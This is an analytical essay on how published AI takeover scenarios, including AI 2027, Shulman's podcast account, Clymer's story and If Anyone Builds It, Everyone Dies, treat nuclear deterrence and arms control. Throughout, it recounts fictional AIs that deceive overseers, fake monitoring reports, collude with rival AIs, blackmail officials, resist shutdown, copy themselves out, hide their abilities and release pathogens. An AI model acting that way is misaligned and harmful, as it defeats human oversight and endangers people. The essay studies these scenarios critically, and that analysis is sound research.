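In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a series of safer models, beginning with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. This lets DeepCent catch up by December 2027. But the President has pooled the computing power of the other leading American companies, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it will soon be too far behind to recover, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

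At this point *AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM. A footnote describes the report as arguing that the dynamics of nuclear mutual assured destruction also apply "to some extent" to AGI. The scenario includes plenty of the sabotage that MAIM relies on, but it deters nobody. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027. China sabotages OpenBrain in return, and both projects continue.

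Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project, and an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Engineers on both sides think they could enforce an agreement. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is sure that the technology would detect cheating, so they do nothing.

In February 2028 OpenBrain has a model called Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. American leaders ask it how to proceed, and it sets out three strategies:

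- The United States could hold its AI back. If China does not do the same, China will end up with an overwhelming advantage.
- It could race until it is strong enough to crush China militarily, or to "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". China might realise what is happening and go to war first, possibly nuclear war, and is already making vague threats.
- It could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to deal with the risks of AI.

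The President chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this strategy "We win, they lose", a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen. The President reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anybody uses nuclear weapons.

This is the largest nuclear gamble in the scenario, but Kokotajlo and colleagues cover it in one sentence and give no probabilities. Some invented ones show how much the risk depends on a timely deal. If there is a 30% chance that China goes to war and a 90% chance that a deal then arrives in time, the risk of nuclear war is 3%. If the chance of a timely deal is only 50%, the risk is 15%.

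The hope of a timely deal is the shakier part. China would have gone to war because it expected to lose its security, so it would stop only if the deal restored that security, which the President's whole strategy is meant to take away. A government that expects its missiles to be useless in a year also has less reason to save them. Still, India and Pakistan kept their fighting conventional in 2025, so the President isn't being absurd. AI 2027 does not recommend his choice, and states in an appendix that it does not endorse many of the decisions in either ending.

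Over the next few months both countries set up zones for robot factories. By May 2028 the robots are at least as dexterous as people for most movements, and the Pentagon gets first pick of them. The robot army is still much smaller than human armies, but it has far more advanced technology, including new drones and missiles. AI 2027 names no weapon in this ending that could find submarines or stop ICBMs, so the threat to nuclear arsenals is vaguer than in the race ending.

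A summit in June fails. OpenBrain now has a superintelligent model, Safer-4, which suspects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and only pretending to serve China. The Americans offer to prove this if China hands over the model, but the Chinese suspect a trick. China does agree to use older models to run American-designed tests at its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats point out that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security there, but the Chinese are not persuaded.

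### The treaty of July 2028

The AIs themselves then negotiate a treaty. As Kokotajlo and colleagues tell it, the process goes like this:

1. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, perhaps through hints in its public writing that it can later deny. It admits that it does not care about China and offers to sell the country out.
2. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative power. Safer-4 and its American masters get most of them, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.
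3. They also write a public treaty, which the authors call a decoy. It gives both governments practically everything they want. DeepCent-2 shows Beijing only this version, while Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal.
4. They design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. No later order or retraining can override this. Consensus-1 enforces the secret deal along with the public one.
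5. They design tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1. From August, chip factories switch over to them, and each country replaces its old chips in stages, timed so that both finish together. The replacement takes several months, and by October a significant minority of the chips are new.

Nuclear deterrence works only while both sides remain vulnerable to retaliation. The treaty in AI 2027 relies instead on Consensus-1. Once most of a country's chips run it, the AI in charge of the country's factories and weapons will refuse to break the agreement, and a government that wanted to attack would first have to win "a tough civil war" at home. Peace would no longer depend on whether each side's missiles could survive a first strike, so a breakthrough in sensors or interceptors would not threaten it.

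An appendix explains why cheating becomes unattractive even before the replacement is complete. If one side breaks the treaty when each country has replaced 30% of its infrastructure, it has to fight the replaced 30% of its own systems as well as everything the other country has. If the two countries are equally strong, the side that cheats would have 70 units of strength against 130, or 50 against 150 once half the infrastructure is new.

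But the two countries are not equally strong, because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If computing power is a fair measure of strength, the United States starts with 500 units and China with 100. An American government that cheated when 30% of the chips had been replaced would have 350 units against 250 (China's 100 plus the 150 American units already replaced), and would probably win. It would be the weaker side only after both countries had replaced more than 40% of their chips, whereas China would be the weaker side if it cheated at any point. So replacing chips at the same pace does not protect the two countries equally, and for the first few months China would still need its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from cheating. AI 2027 relies on a "supermajority" of new chips to keep the peace, which avoids this problem only towards the end of the replacement.

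AI 2027 concedes that nobody could build a treaty-bound AI today. It expects this to become easy once researchers know how to align superintelligence, because an AI that reliably follows a company's rules could reliably follow a treaty. It expects verification to remain tricky. Another appendix describes devices that would sit in a sealed box with each chip and report what the chip was doing, with both countries supervising installation. Each side would still assume that the other had a few secret data centres. AI 2027 argues that this would not matter much, because a small secret site could not keep up with the large monitored ones and Consensus-1 would have to hunt for it.

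All of these methods concern chips, but a nuclear missile can fly without an advanced AI chip. A leader with loyal officers and an old command system could presumably still order a launch unless Consensus-1 had taken over the nuclear forces, and AI 2027 does not say that it has. If it has not, both countries remain as vulnerable to nuclear attack as before, and the treaty supplements deterrence without replacing it.

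The treaty also requires China to trust a superintelligent AI that it can't inspect the way a government can test its missiles or count its submarines. Appendix P claims that the procedure removes the need for trust between the two countries. That may be right, but each government still has to trust its own AI, and in this story the only Chinese AI capable of checking the treaty has betrayed China.

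### The coup of 2030

The treaty keeps the peace for about two years. Around 2030, surprisingly large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests lead to a bloodless, drone-assisted coup and then to democratic elections. The superintelligences in both countries have been planning this for years. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that has United Nations branding but is under "obvious US control".

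In February 2028, Safer-3 said the United States might destroy China from the inside without firing a shot, and the coup does this. Although the President appeared to give up on winning when he signed the treaty, Safer-4 had told the White House about the secret terms, which allowed for a puppet state. "We win, they lose" therefore succeeds, and the public treaty makes it easier by calming China while Consensus-1 spreads through its computers.

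China's nuclear weapons are no help to Party leaders here, because the people on the streets and the data centres running the disloyal AI are Chinese. The leaders could threaten the United States, but they would have to prove to their own officers that it was responsible while their computers were working against them. As in the takeover Amodei feared, there is no clear moment for a nuclear response, but here the autocracy is the country that falls.

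The coup is fairly believable, given that a misaligned AI runs much of the Chinese state. It is less obvious that everyone guarding China's warheads would accept the new government, and AI 2027 does not say who holds the warheads afterwards. It covers the other nuclear powers, including Russia and its 4,400 usable warheads, by mentioning similar events in other countries.

### Two endings without a disarming strike

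The table sets the two endings side by side.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| China's position in AI in late 2027 | Three months behind | Level, with a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power |
| Nuclear danger | Each military hears that the other is preparing new weapons, including an AI-assisted first strike | An AI adviser warns that racing may lead to nuclear war |
| New weapons that threaten arsenals | Undersea drones (proposed) and ICBM interceptors | None named |
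| Treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Whose goals the treaty serves | Those of the two misaligned AIs | Those of the American leadership and the Chinese AI |
| Nuclear use | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| China in 2030 | Dies with the rest of humanity | Loses its government in a coup |

Neither ending shows a disarming strike. An arms buildup threatens nuclear deterrence, and then a settlement between AIs replaces it. The footnote on undersea drones suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues think a disarming strike might become possible. But their plot doesn't depend on one, as Aschenbrenner's argument does, and *AI 2027* is not evidence that one would work.

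The size of the lead is one reason. Aschenbrenner is more confident about a lead of a couple of years, and OpenBrain is never more than a few months ahead. In the race ending, that lead is enough to make Agent-5 "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028, whereas DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. This is close to the situation in which Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive. But Agent-5 has no interest in winning for the United States, so the story never tests his idea. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal and somewhat stronger than its rival, but it prefers to bargain.

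The absence of war also needs explaining. In the race ending, both militaries believe in 2028 that the other may be preparing a nuclear first strike, which is when a false alarm would be most dangerous. AI 2027 does not discuss why war is avoided, but its plot contains a reasonable explanation. The AIs advising the two militaries have already made an agreement, and a nuclear war could destroy their data centres, so they would probably try to calm a crisis. The slowdown ending has no such safeguard before July 2028, yet nothing goes wrong during the roughly five months when two hostile governments build robot armies, one threatens war, and the other bets that the threat is a bluff.

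The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario says the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". It expects the leading country to gain a decisive military advantage by default, and other countries to seek a deal or go to war to avoid surrendering. The summary does not mention nuclear weapons, even though they are the main reason a weaker country might refuse to surrender. Both endings officially finish with a deal, but the deal in the slowdown ending amounts to a Chinese surrender that China does not know about. AI 2027 has no war ending, which would have had to specify whether the missiles still worked.

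### What Kokotajlo has said since

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, discussed nuclear weapons again in July 2026, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. He named five major dangers of superintelligence and put a third world war in the middle, behind loss of control over AI and the concentration of power. To illustrate the risk of war, he asked listeners to imagine being Vladimir Putin, with a nuclear arsenal and a growing fear that AI would "invent some counter" to it "any month now". He expects that probably only one country will have superintelligence at first, and that the balance of power will swing wildly towards that country.

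This claim is blunter than anything in *AI 2027*, where Russia's part in the nuclear story is limited to a hint at "strategic countermeasures". It is also more modest than Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo said only that a leader might come to fear that AI would find a counter to nuclear weapons, and that fear could start a war even if no counter ever appeared.

He also considers nuclear weapons much less dangerous to their owners than AI. An arsenal is extremely unlikely to go off by accident, whereas he thinks it more likely than not, under current conditions, that AI systems will turn on the people who built them. A president could also use superintelligence, but not nuclear weapons, to become a dictator at home. He concluded that a leading country has stronger reasons to restrain itself over AI than it had over nuclear weapons. This view may also explain why *AI 2027* gives nuclear weapons so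 little space, since a rival's missiles are a secondary problem if the worst dangers come from a country's own AI.

The forecast dates have also moved. In the timetable for the race ending, given in an appendix to *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in March 2027, does all AI research tasks better than people by August and becomes superintelligent in December. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. That is about 16 months after the closest milestone in the scenario, but part of the gap is because *AI 2027* used its authors' most likely date rather than their median. Early progress is slower still in the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, where AI has not automated coding by 2028, although Kokotajlo expects real progress to be a bit faster.

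Kokotajlo's main evidence for these dates is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by itself, which the research group METR measures. *AI 2027* predicted that this length would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks that is happening, but he says it is hard to be sure because the best models are too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. He also pointed to the revenue of AI companies. Even on the slower of the two growth trends he described, revenue would reach, by the early 2030s, the level he associates with AGI. This evidence is about the pace of AI progress and doesn't show whether drones can follow submarines.

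If the rest of the story also happened 16 months later, the slowdown treaty would fall in late 2029 and the coup in China around 2031. Nuclear forces usually change little in 16 months, even though AI research can advance considerably in that time.

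## AI takeover stories that avoid the arsenals

In most AI takeover stories, the AI never has to defeat anyone's nuclear forces. A footnote to the race ending of *AI 2027* gives the clearest reason. By December 2027 the misaligned Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "cares much more about reliability than speed". Humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and a risky move might let them stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back for a long time.

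Agent-5 loses almost nothing by waiting, because most of what it is trying to obtain is in space and will still be there in a few years. Suppose a three-year delay reduces what it could ever reach by a millionth. It should then wait if waiting raises its chance of success by more than about one in a million.

Agent-5 runs in American data centres, so the government could still "pull the plug". Nuclear weapons are one of several ways to destroy it, and probably not the most convenient. This isn't deterrence in the usual sense, since nobody has threatened Agent-5 and few people in government suspect it.

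### How Agent-5 gets past the arsenals

Agent-5 starts as an adviser. In late 2027 leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders get direct access to it, and most talk to it for hours every day. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Some copies run on extra-secure computers and are specially trained to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has given them hidden ways to pass on anything useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to know everything of consequence in the US government within a few months. It mostly obeys the rules, and blackmails an official only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

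In the race ending of "AI 2027", Agent-5 gains entry to the armed forces in 2028 by warning of a Chinese first strike. By then the authorities accept almost all its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it. After the 2029 treaty, its successor, Consensus-1, runs the robot economy in both the United States and China. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that they don't. Consensus-1 waits longer than a human would before taking over, because each gain in power makes success more certain.

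In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in the way of its factories. It releases pathogens that spread unnoticed and then kill most of humanity within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

Missile submarines were the reason for the fleet of undersea drones proposed in 2028. Two years later, submarine crews appear only as people who happened to be out of reach of an infection. They might still be able to fire, but they would have no country left to defend and no obvious target. By then, factories and solar panels cover prairies, icecaps and large parts of the ocean, and the 40 or so warheads on a British submarine would destroy very little of them.

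The United States keeps about 970 warheads on submarines, the one part of its arsenal designed to survive the destruction of the government. An AI that has waited years for certainty would presumably want to deal with them before it starts killing people. The undersea drones may already be following every submarine, but AI 2027 doesn't specify this, and its single clause on the subject is too little to explain how the AI would deal with them.

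By 2030, nuclear weapons are no great obstacle to Agent-5, because people have already handed over nearly everything else. Its harder task is in 2027 and 2028, when it has to win the trust of officials who could still switch it off. Whether the ending is believable therefore depends much more on how persuasive an AI could be than on any detail about nuclear weapons.

### Shulman's AI with a deterrent of its own

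In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman described several ways AI could take over. He thinks humans could lose without noticing, at the moment AI systems hack the servers they run on. The tools for monitoring and retraining an AI are software on those servers, so the hacked servers can keep producing reassuring reports.

After that, the AIs have good reason to stay quiet, because the world has only a few giant server farms, in known locations, and someone could still destroy them. If the AIs keep up the pretence, people will keep building chips and robots for them. In the slow version of the takeover, in which nuclear weapons play no part, rivalry between the great powers leads them to build largely automated armies, which one day stop obeying orders.

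In Shulman's account, an AI that moves early would need something to stop governments from bombing its servers. It might move early because it fears discovery, or because a newer model is about to replace it. Shulman suggests it could use pathogens, because designing them takes more knowledge than equipment, while a nuclear programme needs uranium mines and centrifuges. An AI able to kill most people on Earth would be "playing at the level of the superpowers", he says, and governments would have to treat it as they treat a nuclear-armed state.

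Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing everything to an AI that wants to take over. Shulman replied that leaders would have to choose between certain death now and a chance of surviving, perhaps because they catch up later or the AI keeps its promises. The AI could also protect people who surrendered to it and let the rest die. He argues that this would hold off a military response while the AI built infrastructure that no longer depended on people, but he doesn't claim it would be enough to take over the world.

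Shulman is also the only one of these authors who describes a way to defeat nuclear forces. A rogue AI could offer its services to countries behind in the AI race, such as North Korea, Russia or China, in exchange for server farms and workers. It could then help its allies find and destroy enemy missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles in a first strike. This is the same disarming strike that Aschenbrenner describes, but with a different beneficiary, and it needs the same unproven breakthroughs in detection. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to take the offer. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another would accept it.

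He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

### A provoked war and a pandemic

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the developers of an AI called U3 largely ignore worries about it because they are in a race. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes over their infrastructure. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases pathogens. Clymer, who works on AI safety, calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction.

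U3 needs the war to stay conventional, since a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power stations it runs on. It has to deceive governments enough to make them fight, but not so much that they use nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan managed to limit their fighting in 2025, but they presumably had roughly accurate information about each other. In Clymer's story, U3 has corrupted that information. It might use its position to restrain both sides, but however skilled it was, it could not make a war between nuclear powers safe. Agent-5 in AI 2027 would not take the risk if the chance of escalation were even one in a hundred.

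Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), avoids attention from the beginning. Early on, it could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but solves a few lesser problems instead, because a proof would attract too much interest. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes this example in its comparison, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

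SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the rest of the plot. Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic, and runs it on 2,000 unmonitored chips. For months it earns and steals money, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI projects. It cannot reach some military AI labs because they are not connected to outside networks. Nuclear command systems would presumably be at least as hard to get into. Sable therefore looks for a way to weaken human control while keeping the technology it still depends on, and settles on a pandemic.

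The outbreak looks like an accident. The authorities arrest a researcher and find in the logs of the AI model he used that it repeatedly warned him against his plan. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead. Governments have given every AI chip in the world to a smaller version of Sable, which designs treatments for individual patients, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. SuperSummary's account of the story mentions no nuclear weapons. They would seem to be of little use, since the governments that own them believe Sable is saving their citizens.

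### The scenario in which governments threaten to launch

Nuclear threats do appear in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*. In this version, OpenBrain has two close American competitors, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits in a commentary that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 just "rolls over and dies".

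Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. It then leaks copies of itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to protect them from American domination. The United States responds by sanctioning any country that hosts Agent-4 and offering free access to a safer AI, Elara-3, to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4. Those three and China, where Deep-2 has similar influence, hold about 5,380 of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, or 55%.

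Many of these governments let Agent-4 choose targets for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it hides backdoors in other governments' military software. But a footnote specifies that neither AI has managed to compromise any country's nuclear command systems, so the two AIs can only influence the people who would order a launch.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are inclined to ignore the warnings. Elara-3 agrees that ignoring them might normally be rational, but points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys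 much of Iran's drone infrastructure and takes no further action.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't push the crisis far enough, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. If the two AIs care only about the expected amount, a guaranteed 75% is worth much more to them than a 10% chance of winning everything. Elara-3's side also has reason to accept, because it would probably win a war, but an enormous number of people would die.

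The nuclear threats help the two AIs even though nobody carries them out. Without the risk of a catastrophic war, the United States would have had much less reason to give up three quarters of space to a weaker opponent.

The table compares the five accounts.

| Story | Role of nuclear weapons | How the AI proceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A reason for the AI to wait | Advises leaders, runs the military, then releases pathogens | Humanity dies in 2030 |
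| Shulman's account (Patel) | A model for the AI's own deterrent, and targets for its allies | Hides, or threatens and bargains if it has to move early | Several possible takeovers |
| U3 (Clymer) | None in the provoked war, which is conventional | Sets major powers against each other, then releases pathogens | The AI takes over |
| Sable (SuperSummary) | None mentioned | Hides, then offers treatment in a pandemic it caused | Humanity dies |
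| Agent-4 and Deep-2 (AI Futures Project) | Russia and China threaten to use them | Spread through many governments and stir up conflict | The AIs get three quarters of space |

### Why retaliation fails against an AI

A threat of retaliation works only if the defender can tell who attacked, can destroy something the attacker values, and has leaders who would give the order. An AI could undermine all of these conditions, although no AI in these scenarios does so from the start.

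Identifying the attacker is fairly easy in a missile attack, because satellites can detect where the missile was launched. A pandemic has no launch site, and people may be infected long before anybody notices. In the Sable story, the authorities investigate and find a plausible human culprit. In *AI 2027*, people die within hours, so the question of who did it hardly comes up. A launch-on-warning system would not help, because it is designed to detect missiles.

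Hiding still carries some risk for the AI. A government may retaliate against the wrong country, and the resulting nuclear war could destroy the AI's hardware. Sable avoids this by making its attack look like an accident. U3 takes a much greater risk because it gets countries to blame each other.

Shulman argues that mutual destruction would be a much weaker deterrent against a rogue AI, because the AI might not care what happens to individual copies of itself. Developers constantly create and delete copies during training, so goals that survive this process probably don't include keeping any particular copy alive. Destroying a data centre would then deprive the AI of some computing power, but not of anything it values for its own sake.

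The AI would still have reason to protect some copies of itself and the means to run them. Copies are easy to hide because storage is cheap, but running a large model takes a lot of equipment. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, take up 80 terabytes. The best chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single running copy would need between 500 and 1,000 of them. Sable runs on only 2,000 chips, 1% of the number used in its original test run at Galvanic. That many would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre, and a nuclear strike would be useless unless the attacker knew which data centre to hit.

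The supply chain is the better target because chips wear out, and making new ones takes a worldwide network of factories and power stations, most of which need human workers. A nuclear war would wreck that network. Until the AI can do without it, humans can threaten to destroy it, although doing so would also destroy their own civilisation. Shulman expects a rogue AI to escape this problem by building what he calls seeds, isolated sites with enough equipment to regrow an industrial economy. With a few of those, it could start a nuclear war itself and rebuild afterwards. He concedes that this is "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology, a seed would have to be very large and would therefore be hard to hide.

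Spreading across countries also protects an AI. The United States could bomb a data centre in Nevada with ordinary aircraft or cut off its electricity, but bombing one in Russia would risk nuclear retaliation. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 has no nuclear weapons, but it runs in countries that have them, and their arsenals protect it as they protect everything else there. A secure second-strike capability, which normally promotes stability, therefore makes a rogue AI harder to remove.

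Retaliation also depends on leaders, and an AI that advises them can interfere with the decision. Agent-5 could tell the President that there is no attack or that somebody else is responsible, and by 2028 hardly anyone in authority rejects its advice. An AI without that kind of trust could still frighten leaders. Shulman suggests that it could track them individually and threaten to kill them that day unless they gave in. A president who might risk a war for the country could decide differently if an AI can kill him before he gives the order.

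But influence over leaders can also make a launch more likely. Russia and China make their nuclear threats while getting advice from misaligned AIs. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why those AIs accept more risk than people would. They expect to become irrelevant anyway if the United States pulls ahead, so they put little value on survival alone. They also value a future spread across galaxies so highly that, to them, a small chance of it justifies a large chance of destruction. These AIs may therefore suggest nuclear bluffs to leaders who usually care more about surviving.

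All of this assumes that the AI has been hidden or trusted for some time. If its developers catch it early, it has no allies, no seeds and no pathogens, and they can turn it off without involving the armed forces. Nuclear weapons come too late if nobody catches it until the robot economy is complete. They matter most in between, when a government knows that an AI is hostile and can't reach it by ordinary means, but the AI still depends on human industry. The scenario with Agent-4 and Deep-2, in which governments threaten to launch, takes place in this period. The AIs in the other scenarios mostly stay secret until it is over.

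### Do the authors just avoid the hard part?

There is some evidence that the AIs in these stories avoid nuclear weapons because their writers don't want to write about nuclear war. In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's scenario, the author writes that the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, after which the AIs would have attempted a takeover and "world war would ensue". He couldn't tell which outcome was more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was "more tractable to model". Kokotajlo comments that the shift from upheaval to a grand treaty seems to him a bit too fast and too optimistic. He adds that similar things happen quite often in his group's exercises, but that there might also have been a third world war.

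The Sable story has a different weakness in that it relies on luck. The pandemic gets out partly because a security monitor is distracted and the neighbours are playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. Sable may have arranged some of this, but a plan that depends on so many events could easily go wrong. A review on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes this part of the book as "a specific sci-fi story" meant only as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same. According to SuperSummary, they predict only that humanity loses.

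The five accounts also have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In each, the AI kills people with pathogens or threatens to. If such an attack is much harder than the authors assume, or if better public health makes it much less deadly, all five lose their main way around the arsenals. Two of the accounts come from the same organisation, and the later one's author says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier one.

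The best reply is that an AI planning a takeover would also look for the easiest route. A frontal attack on a nuclear power would be an odd choice for a capable AI, so leaving it out doesn't make a story unrealistic.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to the book. They conclude that even if the world secured its laboratories and computer networks, a superintelligence would find another way. It might start a religion, or buy robots and build its own secret laboratory, but most likely it would do something people can't anticipate. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves.

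The comparison with chess assumes too much. Chess players start with equal pieces and take turns, but an AI inside a company's data centre starts with almost nothing, and its opponents can unplug it. The claim that the AI would always find another route is also impossible to test, because its proponents can suggest a new route whenever one is blocked.

Shulman uses a more demanding standard. He told Patel that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch several ways it could happen. He also said he preferred routes that need little new technology, because he thought public discussion lacked them. The stories meet this standard fairly well. An AI could hide, make itself useful, find a protector or turn governments against each other, and it wouldn't need to locate nuclear-armed submarines to do any of these. So it is reasonable to think a working arsenal would not stop a capable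 and patient AI. The stories don't show that a takeover would succeed, and Shulman himself thought a forcible one less likely than not.

Not every AI would be in a position to wait. Agent-5 can wait because it has reached an agreement with its only serious rival. Agent-4 expects Elara-3 to overtake it soon, so it gambles on a crisis among nuclear-armed states, with a 10% chance of success. Shulman's reasons for an early takeover attempt, fear of discovery and of replacement by a newer model, would be stronger if several companies were closely matched and releasing new models every few months. An AI in that kind of race would be more likely to act while people could still use nuclear weapons against it.

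## What slower scenarios do with nuclear weapons

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, officials first worry about nuclear deterrence less than a year before the treaty. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the dangerous period lasts a decade, and people control the nuclear weapons for roughly all of it. The US and Chinese governments therefore have to avoid war for ten years while AI as good as the best human experts transforms their economies.

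Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario because it is meant to show what good decisions could achieve. Other countries behave as they naturally would, and try to thwart America when that serves their interests. American restraint in the story is therefore not evidence of how real American governments would behave, but Chinese cooperation is supposed to be believable.

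### How the deal makes cheating hard

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, and most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

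The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The plan calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and give China a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that governments could also adjust the speed of the public projects to stay ahead of any secret one.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a passage that puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that such a chance "would not be worth taking in the first place". The commenter objects that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal slows the United States. Even a 5% chance of permanent supremacy is worth taking if failure carries no penalty. The passage's conclusion holds only if a country that gets caught faces a heavy penalty.

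Nuclear arms control is the plan's main precedent for how long such a deal might last. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that START and New START lasted a few decades, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two, before it falls apart. He also lists nuclear war among the dangers that build up while the world waits for safe AI.

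### Arsenals in an economy that doubles every year

From the mid-2030s, Plan A caps AI at the level of top human experts, but the number of AIs and robots keeps growing. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that countries limit economic growth to about one doubling a year because they fear faster growth would be destabilising. In Astral Codex Ten's example of this danger, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be nine times the size of China's after ten years and "could easily crush its rival".

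The arithmetic is right if the two economies start equal, since 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3. But the military conclusion doesn't follow. The American economy is already hundreds of times bigger than North Korea's, and North Korea's nuclear weapons still make an invasion extremely dangerous. A richer country can crush a nuclear power only if it can buy something that defeats nuclear missiles, such as enough sensors and interceptors.

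It might not take superintelligence to build systems that could undermine nuclear deterrence. pimpale argues that satellite surveillance, space-based missile defence and better weapons guidance all rely on known technologies that are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI that automated most of the engineering could cut unit costs by orders of magnitude, and pimpale expects AI to be capable of much of this work in the mid-2030s. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also gives the mid-2030s as when AI-assisted research could begin to upset mutual assured destruction.

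By then the world in Plan A has an enormous workforce of AI engineers, and the AI Futures Project expects average wealth to rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. So delaying superintelligence is not enough to protect anyone's second-strike capability, which depends on parity between the two main powers. They raise the limit on AI capabilities together, and keep AI-driven industry in special economic zones that all parties monitor. A factory making thousands of interceptors would be hard to hide there. Inspectors would have more trouble with satellites, because the same satellite can watch crops or mobile launchers.

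A deal that keeps the United States and China at parity could still weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent. pimpale thinks only those two countries could plausibly attempt a disarming strike. Both could improve their sensors and interceptors at the same pace without breaking the deal, and Russia's missiles would then be less of a deterrent to either. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for AI services, data centres and a share of the wealth. Alexander writes that including them isn't strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. That reason doesn't account for Russia's nuclear missiles, which Russia can fire without AI.

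Kokotajlo is less dismissive of other countries. He told Rodriguez and Cox that most major ones would join a body called the Consortium within a year or two, though he admitted the scenario does "sort of handwave" over how much power each would have.

The deal would also appeal more to China if its leaders expected superintelligence to defeat their nuclear arsenal, or at least feared that it might. In the same interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that China will want a deal once it realises it can't catch up, because it could not accept the United States having superintelligence even six months earlier. Chinese leaders would find that lead much less alarming if they trusted their missiles to protect them in the meantime.

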